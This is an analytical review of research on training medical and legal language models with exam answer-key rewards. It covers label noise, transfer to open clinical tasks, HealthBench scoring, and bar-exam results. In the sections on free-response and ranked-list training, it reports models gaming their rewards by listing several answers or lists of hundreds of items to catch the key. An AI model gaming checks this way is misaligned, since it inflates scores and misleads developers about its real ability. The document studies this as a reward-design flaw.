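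A wrong exam key marks the same wrong letter correct on every attempt, so more attempts can't average the error out. Even if only 3% of the keys in a training set are wrong and the reward looks reliable overall, training pushes the model toward the wrong answer on each of those questions. Cai and colleagues state that their formulas assume error rates that don't depend on the question or the answer, though their corrections also worked in some tests that broke this assumption.

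The harm from a wrong label also depends on whether the model ever produces that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the labels. An "inactive" wrong label was a string that the model would almost never write. All its attempts then failed, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from the problem. An "active" wrong label was a mistake that the model had made, so training reinforced it.

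With 10% of the labels wrong, the model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests under inactive noise and 38.2% under active noise. With 50% wrong, the mathematics averages were nearly equal, but on three multiple-choice tests in other subjects the model averaged 57.2% under inactive noise and 49.1% under active noise. With 90% active noise, its mathematics average fell to 21.7%, below its 24.8% before training.

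A wrong key on a multiple-choice exam will nearly always reward some wrong answers during training, because it is one of a few listed options and even a blind guess will sometimes match it. Wrong keys should therefore do more harm per question than random wrong numbers in a set of mathematics problems, which a model would rarely produce.

The harm to expect at realistic error rates is less clear. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and found that, in most settings, results stayed close to those of clean training until more than 30% of the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level. In their mathematics experiments, accuracy dropped by about 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by nearly 10 points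 when all were wrong. These results differ less than the titles suggest, since a 1.5-point loss could still count as close to clean training. If medicine is similar, the roughly 3% of MedQA answer keys that Google's doctors unanimously rejected would probably lower a model's accuracy by less than a point.

Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors, in a task where models turn plain-language questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples, and models trained on the original set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected one. A correction from Cai and colleagues did not reliably help. The share of faulty examples, 62%, was far higher than it appears to be in MedQA.

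Earlier researchers had reported that models could learn mathematics even from labels that were all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked those labels and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer but the official key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to match the same answer written in another form. A single key can therefore mark good answers wrong even in mathematics, though in that field a careful check can usually settle which answers are right.

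There is a little evidence from medicine itself. A program created PubMedQA's large training set by turning research abstracts into yes/no questions and checking for negative wording to decide the answers. When Liu and colleagues doubled a small MedQA training set from 1,200 to 2,400 questions, average accuracy on their six tests rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. Doubling a PubMedQA set of the same size left the average at about 55.6%, and adding PubMedQA questions to a mix of the other two training sets lowered it. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, but the PubMedQA questions were also shorter and easier to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

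Yang and colleagues propose a way to correct labels without experts. They replace a question's original label with the model's most common answer if that answer keeps becoming more frequent and stays the same over several rounds. In their mathematics tests, this raised average scores by 3.9 points under active noise. The method could also correct some wrong exam keys. On a disputed question, however, it would only replace the examiners' preferred answer with the model's, with no evidence that the model's is better.

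Errors that share a pattern are more worrying than scattered ones because a model can learn a general rule from them, which it can't do from a few mistyped letters on unrelated topics. Suppose that every negligence question in a training set follows the majority rule on shared fault. Each keyed answer is correct under the exam's instructions, but a model trained on them would learn to tell an injured client in Virginia that partial blame only reduces the payment, when in that state it usually bars payment altogether. A model could also pick up a bias from medical exams, for instance if examiners tended to prefer acting to waiting.

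The usual tests would not reveal such a habit. In the mathematics experiments, researchers scored the models against answers they knew to be right, so the damage from wrong labels showed up as a lower score. The MedQA test questions, however, come from the same kind of exam as the training questions. Any preferences in the training keys are likely to recur in the test keys, where a model that has learned them will score higher.

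## Do gains from exam rewards carry over to open clinical tasks?

Training a model to pick the right letter usually raises its scores on other multiple-choice exams, but improves its performance on open clinical tasks much less. In one experiment, a model trained this way gained at least 8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 3 on questions without options, and almost nothing when it had to list several possible answers. In another, training on exam answers alone only slightly improved a model's replies in conversations about health.

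### Five kinds of test

A gain is better evidence of clinical skill when the test is further from the training reward. From nearest to furthest, the main tests are:

1. **New questions from the same exam.** A model that trained on MedQA's training questions takes MedQA's test questions. The format stays the same, and so do any habits of the exam writers.
2. **Another multiple-choice exam.** The questions come from other writers and sometimes another country, but the model still picks a letter.
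3. **Exam questions without options.** The stem still supplies the facts and there is still one key, but the model has to come up with the answer.
4. **Open consultation.** Someone describes a problem in their own words, and the model decides what to tell them and whether to ask for more information.
5. **Simulated care.** The model talks to a simulated patient over many turns, and learns some facts only if it asks for them.

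The best-known claims of transfer are based on results from other multiple-choice exams. Med-RLVR beat supervised training by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, and all six of AlphaMed's tests had a fixed set of answers. Later experiments have tested exam-trained models on free-response questions and open consultations.

### Free response after training on letters

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested models in three formats on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro. The first format was ordinary multiple choice. For the second, a language model rewrote the questions that could stand without options, and the model under test gave a short answer. In the third, the model under test gave a ranked list of possible answers and got credit if the answer in the key was anywhere on the list. A language model judged whether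 the short answers and list items matched the key.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the exam questions that Liu and colleagues had used for AlphaMed. They rewarded the model for choosing the keyed letter and also for laying out its reasoning correctly. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter AlphaMed, which Liu and colleagues had trained from the same Qwen model.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free response | Ranked list |
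|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen before training, prompted to reason | 31.2% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen after training on letters | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B, prompted to reason | 37.5% | 24.5% | 20.8% |

The multiple-choice gain of 26 points, from 13.4% to 39.3%, greatly overstates what Qwen learned about medicine. Two of the four test sets have four options per question and the other two have up to ten, so guessing would average about 18%. Qwen scored below that before training, yet it answered 43% of the free-response questions correctly. It evidently knew a good deal of medicine but often failed to give a letter that the scoring program could read. Asking it to reason first raised its score to 31.2% without any training. The reward therefore added about 8 points beyond that, and some of those may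 also come from better formatting.

Free-response accuracy rose by only 3 points. This gain isn't strictly comparable to the multiple-choice gain, because the free-response set leaves out questions that can't be answered without their options. Still, if the model had learned much new medicine from the reward, more of the improvement should have appeared without the options.

Performance on the ranked lists hardly changed. The untrained model did better when prompted to reason, but those lists averaged 185 items, many of them repeats. After training on answer letters, the lists averaged just over two items.

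### Did AlphaMed forget its medicine?

AlphaMed-7B scored about the same as the newly trained Qwen model on multiple choice but 37 points lower on free response. Both started from the same model and were trained on the same questions with a reward for the correct answer letter. AlphaMed also scored 34 points below untrained Qwen on free response. Training might have removed some of its medical knowledge, or its ability to express that knowledge in this format.

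Most of the evidence suggests that AlphaMed's low free-response accuracy comes from the change in format more than from missing medical knowledge. Asking the model to reason first raised that accuracy from 9.5% to 24.5%. The prompt added no medical facts, so the model must already have had the knowledge needed for the additional correct answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues then trained AlphaMed further on free-response versions of the exam questions, which raised its free-response accuracy to 38.4% while keeping its multiple-choice ability. This result is weaker evidence because the extra training could have taught the model some medicine. But AlphaMed had already trained on the same questions in multiple-choice form, so new facts are unlikely to explain the 29-point rise from 9.5%.

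AlphaMed still scores about 5 points below untrained Qwen. It may have lost some medical knowledge, or the retraining may not have fully restored its ability to give short answers.

It is unclear why one model lost this ability and the other kept it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues point out that AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps and had no separate reward for format. But when they doubled the length of their own training, or removed the format reward, their results barely changed. Training on answer letters can therefore damage free-response answers, but does not always do so. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal the damage, since AlphaMed scored slightly higher on them.

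### Training on other answer formats

Rewarding free-response answers directly did not solve the problem, even though this reward looked closer to the task, because the check was easy to exploit. The team rewarded Qwen whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in its final answer, so the model learned to give several answers where one belonged. The judge used for testing penalised this, and free-response accuracy fell to 25.2%, well below the 46.3% that the model reached after training on option letters.

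For ranked lists, the team tried three rewards. One gave full credit if the key was anywhere on the list. Another gave $1/r$ if the key was in position $r$, so a key in third place earned a third of the credit. Both used text matching to find the key. The third kept the $1/r$ rule but had a language model decide which items matched the key.

All three rewards raised list accuracy, from 40.0% to between 56.6% and 61.6%. Some of that gain came from longer lists. The highest-scoring model's lists averaged 17 items, which gave it many more chances to include the keyed answer than a list of two would. The gain from the reward with a language-model judge is more convincing, because that model reached 60.9% with lists of four or five items. But its free-response accuracy fell from 43.2% to 30.4%.

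List accuracy can be misleading. Qwen3-4B, a smaller, newer model, scored 71.6% after training with the reward for a match anywhere on the list, compared with 68.5% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its lists averaged more than 700 items, while Gemini's had three or four.

The team also tried training without rewards. They had a larger Qwen model write worked solutions to the exam questions, kept those that matched the answer key, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate them. The trained model scored 39.6% on multiple choice and 48.0% on free response, slightly better than after reward training. Gains from imitation can therefore carry over to free response at least as well as gains from an exam reward, provided the examples include reasoning. Med-RLVR's comparison model, by contrast, had learned only to output answer letters.

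These free-response questions are very different from a consultation, and the grader still accepts only one answer to each. This restriction had little effect in the team's own check, because few of the lists marked wrong contained another answer that experts had accepted.

### HealthBench and its hard subset

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used test of open consultation. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each with a rubric written by physicians. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) includes an example in which someone has had mild ear pain for a couple of days and has "standard ear drops" from the pharmacy. A good reply explains possible causes, such as an infection, earwax or swimmer's ear. A reply loses points if it recommends the drops without finding out what they are.

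The rubrics have about 11 criteria on average. A language model, officially OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

Suppose the ear-pain rubric gave 5 points for explaining the causes, 7 for asking about fever or discharge, 8 for saying when to see a doctor and −6 for recommending the unknown drops. A reply that explained the causes and recommended the drops would earn 5 − 6 = −1 out of a possible 20, or −5%.

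Unlike a multiple-choice exam, this scoring can give the model credit for asking about a missing fact or admitting uncertainty. A model that mentions two reasonable treatments but prefers the wrong one can still earn some points. The physicians still decide what earns points, and a later section covers the flaws of rubrics.

HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for strong models, and even recent models score low on it. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 32.1% and the older GPT-5.2 scored 40.5%.

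### Why a score of zero can mislead

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, tested five small medical models on HealthBench Hard, and all five scored zero overall. The table also includes a result from elsewhere in the paper for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for AlphaMed-7B, m1-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B.

| Model | Accuracy | Communication quality | Instruction following | Total |
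|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.4 | 45.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 6.2 | 45.1 | 31.9 | 0 |
| m1-7B | 6.1 | 45.5 | 31.7 | 0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 8.9 | 47.0 | 32.6 | 0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 7.9 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 0 |
| MedReason-8B | 5.5 | 25.1 | 15.3 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that medical training alone does not prepare a model for open consultation. They note that most of the models had been trained mainly on structured questions and answers, which give little practice in gathering information over several turns or telling a patient when to seek urgent help.

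The total of zero is weak evidence for this because HealthBench reports a negative average as zero, so a model that improved from −30% to −2% would score zero both times. Bablani and colleagues report a Hard score of zero for almost every method they tried on open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The untrained Qwen model also scores zero, so the totals don't show whether exam training helped, hurt or did nothing.

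The other columns are more useful because their scores are above zero. AlphaMed is within two points of untrained Qwen on all three measures, and its accuracy is almost identical. The exam reward substantially raised AlphaMed's multiple-choice score, but there was no matching gain in open conversation. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B gained 2.5 points in accuracy, but it had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to rewards for choosing the right answer letter.

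AlphaMed's communication score also suggests that its free-response problem may be limited to prompts that ask for a short final answer. If training had left it unable to write normal replies, that score should have fallen well below Qwen's.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also hard to improve on open clinical tasks. Bablani and colleagues trained it on 2,000 HealthBench conversations, with rewards based on the physicians' own rubrics. Its score on other conversations from the full benchmark rose from 16.9% to 19.3%. If direct training adds so little, the lack of a visible gain from exam training is not a failing specific to exam rewards.

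Newer small models have more room to improve. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which initially scored 7.0% on the Hard subset, by rewarding it for meeting rubrics that a language model had written for medical conversations. Its score rose to 27.5% with 2,000 conversations and 37.3% with 28,000, but its communication score fell from 57.5 to 42.1 over the same training.

### Exam rewards and rubric rewards compared

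Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of exam rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not yet tuned to follow instructions, on two sets of 10,000 examples. One set consisted of MedQA and MedMCQA questions, with a reward for choosing the option marked correct. The other consisted of open questions and rubrics that GPT-5 Chat wrote from published case reports. A small language model graded the open answers.

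The team compared training on exam rewards alone, rubric rewards alone and both together. Exam rewards alone produced strong exam scores but, according to the paper, "only slightly" improved open answers. Rubric rewards alone showed the opposite pattern. Combining the rewards worked well on both exams and open tasks, and beat rubric rewards alone even on the open tasks.

The small gain from exam rewards on the full HealthBench is more informative than the zeros on HealthBench Hard, because the model had plenty of room to improve on the full benchmark. It scored 22.1% before training and 59.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward. The exam-only gain is harder to interpret because the starting model couldn't yet follow instructions. Such a model might improve on HealthBench just by learning to finish a coherent answer on any subject, so even the small gain may reflect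 little improvement in medicine.

The result of training on both rubrics and exam questions is more favourable to exam rewards. Rubrics may teach a model what to cover and when to ask questions, while exam questions may train it to get the diagnosis right. If so, exam training helps with open consultations once the model has learned how to conduct them. But if training on both was longer or more varied than training on rubrics alone, that might explain the difference.

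The two rewards also came with different questions, since the exam questions were short cases with answer options and the rubric questions came from case reports. The rubric training had another advantage, because its grader had learned from GPT-4.1's judgments and GPT-4.1 also grades HealthBench. Some of the gain from rubric rewards could therefore come from learning what GPT-4.1 tends to accept. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison between the exam-trained model and the model it started from.

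The team's largest model, HuatuoGPT-3-27B, used an expanded mix of both kinds of data. It scored 70.1% on HealthBench, compared with 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 48.1% on MedXpertQA, where Astra scored 64.4%. A model can therefore lead another in open consultation without having more of the knowledge that exams test. HuatuoGPT-3's final scores can't show how much its exam rewards contributed, because the model also learned from rubrics and another model's answers.

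### Does training on open tasks raise exam scores?

If exams and consultations draw on the same clinical judgment, training on open tasks should also improve exam scores. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *ConRub-Med*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 5,166 open questions, most of them medical. For each question, three language models independently proposed criteria for a good answer, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. During training, a judge gave each answer +1 for every criterion it covered correctly, 0 for every one it left out and −1 for every one it got wrong.

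The table shows the model's scores before and after training. DiagnosisArena is a set of difficult diagnosis questions, here in multiple-choice form.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | +32.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.6 | 17.0 | +0.4 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.7 | 44.2 | +3.5 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5 | 59.1 | +1.6 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | −4.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 78.4 | 79.5 | +1.1 |

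Scores rose on four of the five fixed-answer tests, but the average across all five rose only from 53.9% to 54.3%. Zhu and colleagues ran the training once, so changes of about a point could be chance. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B scored 63.0% on MedMCQA, higher than the trained model, but zero on HealthBench Hard. Even allowing for the floor at zero, the two tests measure different things in models of this size.

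HealthBench resembles a rubric-trained model's training more closely than an exam does, so the model's 33-point gain on HealthBench is comparable to an exam-trained model's gain on another exam. The resemblance is even closer in InfiMed-ORBIT, where the model that wrote the training rubrics used physician rubrics from HealthBench as examples. Wang and colleagues excluded the Hard conversations used for the test, so the trained model had not seen the test's answers, but it had trained on criteria of the same kind.

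Models improved a lot on tasks similar to the ones they were rewarded for and only a little on less similar ones. This could mean that exams and consultations require different skills, or that both kinds of training mostly teach a model how its answers will be scored. HealthBench and exam scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Practice with simulated patients

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for something closer to a full medical visit. Gemini talked to patients played by another language model, for up to 60 messages per case, and could record its findings and plans in a documentation system. Some patients hid information, resisted advice or tried to manipulate it. The reward covered diagnosis, management, screening, communication, documentation and conversational style, with penalties for safety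 failures.

One of these patients is Wendi, a 33-year-old whose lips have been swelling since the previous night. She suspects an allergy but has no hives or itching. If the model asks about medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill", and gives its name only if asked. ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs, can cause this kind of swelling. An exam item would probably name the drug in the stem, and the candidate would only have to recognise its side effect. With Wendi, the model also has to realise that the name matters and ask for it.

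The training improved performance on new simulated cases. With difficult patients, the share of cases in which the model's diagnosis scored at least 4 out of 5 rose from 81% to 88%, and missed warning signs fell by 31%. Clinicians who compared the two models without knowing which was which preferred the trained one overall in 87.6% of 97 cases. They preferred its information gathering in 90.7% of cases and its management plan in 75.3%. The largest of these advantages was in information gathering, which exam questions don't require because they supply the facts.

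Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of care. In a test with several visits by the same patient, the model's score for management rose from 80.1% to 88.4%. It also improved on cancer cases, a specialty not included in its training. On AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, two outside tests with simulated consultations, Liévin and colleagues report "consistent directional improvements". This claim is weaker than those they make for their own cases, because improvements can be consistent in direction but small.

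ResidencyRL doesn't test whether gains from exam rewards carry over, because it didn't use exam rewards. It does suggest that a capable model can still have much to learn about conducting a consultation. The patients were simulated, and a language model provided the training scores, so some of the gains may reflect quirks of those models. The clinicians' preferences make it less likely that this explains all of the gains. Liévin and colleagues say the method still needs testing in real clinical work.

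### What would isolate the exam reward?

Several differences between models and tests can look like transfer or hide it:

- **Format failures.** If the starting model can't give its answer in the required form, learning to do so looks like learning medicine. A prompted starting score, such as Qwen's 31.2%, removes some of this effect.
- **Contamination.** Models may have seen the exam questions before. Removing the options doesn't erase that memory, and AgentClinic also takes some of its cases from MedQA.
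- **Distillation.** Models such as m1 learned from solutions that a stronger model had written. Their scores reflect the stronger model's reasoning as well as the exam questions.
- **Mixed data.** HuatuoGPT-3 and the KMed team's model trained on both exam questions and open tasks, so their final scores don't show which helped.
- **Model graders.** Wang and colleagues give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a Hard score of 7.0 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, but list a more lenient reference score of 24.4. The choice of grader matters during training too. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues replaced the judge in one of their ranked-list experiments, the trained model's free-response accuracy rose from 30.4% to 43.2%.

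A cleaner experiment would start with several copies of one model that already follows instructions. One copy would train on exam questions and be rewarded for giving the letter in the answer key. Another would train on the same questions for the same number of steps, but be rewarded for giving any listed letter in the correct format. Comparing the two would show what the model learned from the answer key. A third copy could train on the same cases with a rubric reward, to show whether exam letters are a good substitute for more expensive feedback.

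All the copies would then take the five kinds of test, from new exam questions to simulated care. The tests should use cases that no model could have seen before. The researchers should report negative HealthBench averages as they are, and physicians should grade some of the answers without knowing which training produced them. Repeating each training run would show whether a gain of two or three points was more than chance. The researchers should also report separately on cases where experts disagree, because a model could improve on clear cases without improving on disputed ones.

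Chen and colleagues come closest to this design. They separate exam rewards from rubric rewards and test the results on open consultation, but all three versions earned rewards for content, so the comparison can't show how much of the slight gain from exam rewards came from learning medicine and how much from learning to give an orderly answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues started with a model that already followed instructions and trained it on answer letters alone, but they tested it only on exam questions and rewritten versions of them.

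## Do bar exams and other legal tests show the same pattern?

In a lawsuit, each side pays a lawyer to argue for its own answer to the same question, and both lawyers may argue well. A judge then settles the matter by authority. A ruling by the highest court is the law until that court or a legislature changes it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the US Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final, not the other way round. In medicine, by contrast, a tumour grows or shrinks regardless of what the doctors have agreed.

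The legal results partly resemble the medical ones. GPT-4 did much better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions than on its essays, and training on exam answers has raised exam scores more than scores on other legal tests. But law has far fewer studies than medicine, and the largest test with both formats doesn't show that open questions are harder for models.

### Is there a right answer to record?

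If a town bans vehicles from its park, the ban clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning and a doubtful area around it, which he called the penumbra. Judges apply the rule to cases in the core, but in the penumbra they have to make a choice that existing law does not dictate.

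Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, disagreed. One of his favourite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate, and the state's law on wills made no exception for murderers. The court still refused him the inheritance, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Two of the seven judges dissented. Dworkin thought the majority was applying existing law, because law includes the principles that best explain and justify a legal system's past decisions. In his view, even a hard case therefore has a right answer. Able lawyers will still disagree about what it is, and no procedure can prove which of them is right.

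An answer key is suspect in a hard case whether Hart or Dworkin is right. On Hart's view, there may be no correct answer until a court has ruled, so the examiners have to choose one themselves. On Dworkin's view, there is a correct answer, but lawyers can reach it only through the kind of interpretation they disagree about, so the key records one side of that disagreement.

Neither view casts doubt on answer keys for easy questions, and Hart thought that clear rules guide a very large part of legal life. Heydari and Leowald (2026) agree in *Closing the Loop*, and argue that the clear part grows as courts decide more cases. They draw on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that this matters more than its recreational use. A later court must then reach the same result for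 a motorised scooter that poses the same danger. An ambulance involves a reason that no earlier case has weighed, so the court remains free to decide either way.

It is hard to measure how much of law is clear-cut. Appeal courts mostly hear hard cases, because people seldom pay to fight over a clear one, and bar examiners keep mostly clear questions, so neither appeals nor exam questions are a fair sample. Clear rules do matter in practice. Heydari and Leowald cite a bulletin for Oregon lawyers in which missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims.

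### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which most states used. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing.

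Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where GPT-4's reported percentile came from. The exam's publisher releases no percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites no source for the figure. The researchers who ran the test mentioned a score "approaching the 90th percentile" in a footnote to an early draft of their paper, based on a chart from a recent sitting. The figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat candidates tend to score lower than first-time candidates.

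The table shows GPT-4's estimated percentile against four groups.

| Compared with | Multiple choice | Written part | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 95th | 69th | about 90th |
| July candidates | 86th | 48th | 68th |
| First-time candidates | 79th | 42nd | 62nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 69th | 15th | 45th |

The last two rows are rougher estimates than the others because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a normal distribution. His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among those who passed.

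The fall from the 90th percentile to the 45th comes only from changing the comparison group. The difference between multiple choice and writing is more relevant here, and it appears in every row. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice half, so GPT-4's 18-point difference between them is meaningful, at roughly one standard deviation among first-time candidates.

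The writing score is also less reliable than the multiple-choice score. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But the original team graded the essays without the official rubric, by comparing GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland whose own marks are unknown. The graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading, and at first they did not grade blind.

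Even the multiple-choice score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and several worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected the lower percentile. They and Martínez disagree about the right comparison group, but resolving that would not remove the difference between the two halves of the exam. That difference is not strictly a format gap, because the essays and the multiple-choice items ask different questions. It was also measured on a single model from 2023, and later models may write much better essays.

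### What the NextGen exam changes

In July 2026, a first group of states and territories gave the NextGen bar exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners designed to replace the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes nine hours instead of twelve and puts more emphasis on practical skills, such as advising a client or negotiating.

Candidates still answer many separate multiple-choice questions, which now have four to six options and sometimes more than one correct answer. They also answer sets of questions about one client's situation, some multiple-choice and some requiring a short written answer. In longer tasks, candidates receive documents and legal sources and write something that a new lawyer might have to produce.

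These changes bring the exam closer to legal work, but the short answers and longer tasks still need a grader, as the old essays did. A developer who wants a reward without the cost of a grader will still use the multiple-choice questions, which are the part of the exam least like practice.

### Training on legal answer keys

Much of the work on legal exam rewards uses questions from China's national judicial exam, which people must pass to become lawyers, judges or prosecutors. In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small general model used in several of the medical experiments, mostly on JEC-QA, a public collection of these questions. Each question has four options, of which one or more are correct, and the model must choose exactly the right set.

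The first stage of training used DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions that reached the keyed answer. For a tenth of the questions where DeepSeek-R1's answer differed from the key, the team gave the key to another model and had it write an explanation, which then had to pass a quality check. This is useful if DeepSeek-R1 made a mistake. But if its answer was also defensible, the student model learns to argue for a conclusion someone else chose, which is a skill lawyers need but a poor way to decide which side is right.

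The second stage used rewards on 8,000 questions. The total reward for an answer was

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{legal}}$$

The first term is 1 if the answer matches the key, the second is 1 if it follows the required format, and each is otherwise 0. The third is a "legal validity" score of 0, 1 or 2 from a language model that reads the reasoning. The model's instructions mention proper legal citation and the classic form of legal argument, which goes from a rule and the facts to a conclusion. With top marks for validity, a correct, well-formatted answer earns 1.2 and a wrong one earns 0.3.

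The team defines the legal validity score by how far the reasoning agrees with the standard answer, which in this stage contains no reasoning. Despite its name, the score therefore depends on the key, and a sound argument for another option could lose points twice. Adding the score did make training faster and more accurate, but accuracy here also means agreement with the key.

The team also tested each stage of training separately. LawBench and LexEval are broad Chinese legal benchmarks that mix multiple-choice questions with tasks such as extracting information and writing text.

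| Version | Exam questions | LawBench | LexEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.9% | 52.3% | 57.8% |
| Worked solutions only | 33.3% | 52.2% | 58.6% |
| Rewards only | 35.6% | 54.2% | 60.6% |
| Both | 39.5% | 56.6% | 63.5% |

Rewards alone added 5.7 points on the exam questions, 1.9 on LawBench and 2.8 on LexEval. This looks like the medical pattern, with the largest gain on the rewarded format. Some of the LawBench gain may not be transfer, because LawBench also takes some of its questions from JEC-QA. An average over so many tasks can't show whether the model became better at writing or only at choosing options.

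The fully trained model got 53.8% of single-answer questions right but only 23.2% of those with several answers. It was often close on the second kind, and its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct sets, was 67.4%. One round of other agents criticising and revising its answers raised its overall exam accuracy from 39.5% to 50.5%, a bigger gain than all its training had produced. The model therefore probably had more legal knowledge than its first answers showed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only on objective questions and did not evaluate the model's reasoning step by step.

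Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, tried to reward reasoning that actually affects the answer. They also trained Qwen2.5 models on JEC-QA, along with CAIL2018, a collection of Chinese criminal cases. Their method multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

$$\sigma(0.2\,\Delta Q)$$

where $\Delta Q$ measures how much more confident the model is in its answer after reasoning than without it, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If reasoning makes no difference to the model's confidence, the factor is 0.5. If $\Delta Q$ is 5, the factor rises to 0.73, and if it is −5, it falls to 0.27.

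This could discourage the pattern that Zhang and colleagues saw in Med-RLVR, where the model gave a letter first and explained it afterwards. But the method rewards confidence in the correct answer, which sound reasoning can reduce. A good lawyer who thinks through the other side's best argument may become less sure of a correct conclusion, and would then get a smaller reward.

On the kinds of task used in training, the smaller LegalΔ model's average rose from 61.4% to 71.4%. On five other sets of exam-style questions, it rose only from 76.6% to 78.5%. A larger version gained 8.0 points on the first group and 1.9 on the second. Dai and colleagues call all five sets "out-of-domain", but one comes from the national judicial exam, which is also the source of JEC-QA. Both versions improved more on that set than on the other four, so the small average gain partly reflects familiar material.

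The gain that Guo and colleagues found on English-language law questions in MMLU-Pro adds a little evidence, but that test was small and entirely multiple-choice.

### Open questions and longer lists of options

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three language models grade each open answer against a professor's reference answer, and the lowest of the three marks counts. The table shows some of the models that took both kinds of question.

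| Model | Open questions, marks out of 100 | Four options, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6 | 41.0 |

All five models score higher on the open questions than on the multiple-choice ones, the opposite of GPT-4's result on the bar exam. This doesn't show that open questions are easier for the models, because open answers can earn partial credit and multiple-choice answers can't. The topics also differ. About 92% of the multiple-choice questions concern Swiss law, compared with 63% of the open ones, and the models did worse on Swiss law than on international or general topics. For the same reasons, these averages don't support the claim by Fan and colleagues that models struggle especially with open questions.

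A separate experiment on 385 questions gives a fairer comparison because it changes only the number of options, from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. Each question has five legal statements, and the model has to pick the option that correctly lists which ones apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 58.6% to 16.0%.

The longest version lists all 32 combinations of the five statements, so the model has to judge every statement correctly. If it judged each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score would be $p^5$. Gemini's 35.6% would then correspond to a $p$ of about 0.81, and DeepSeek-V3's 16.0% to about 0.69.

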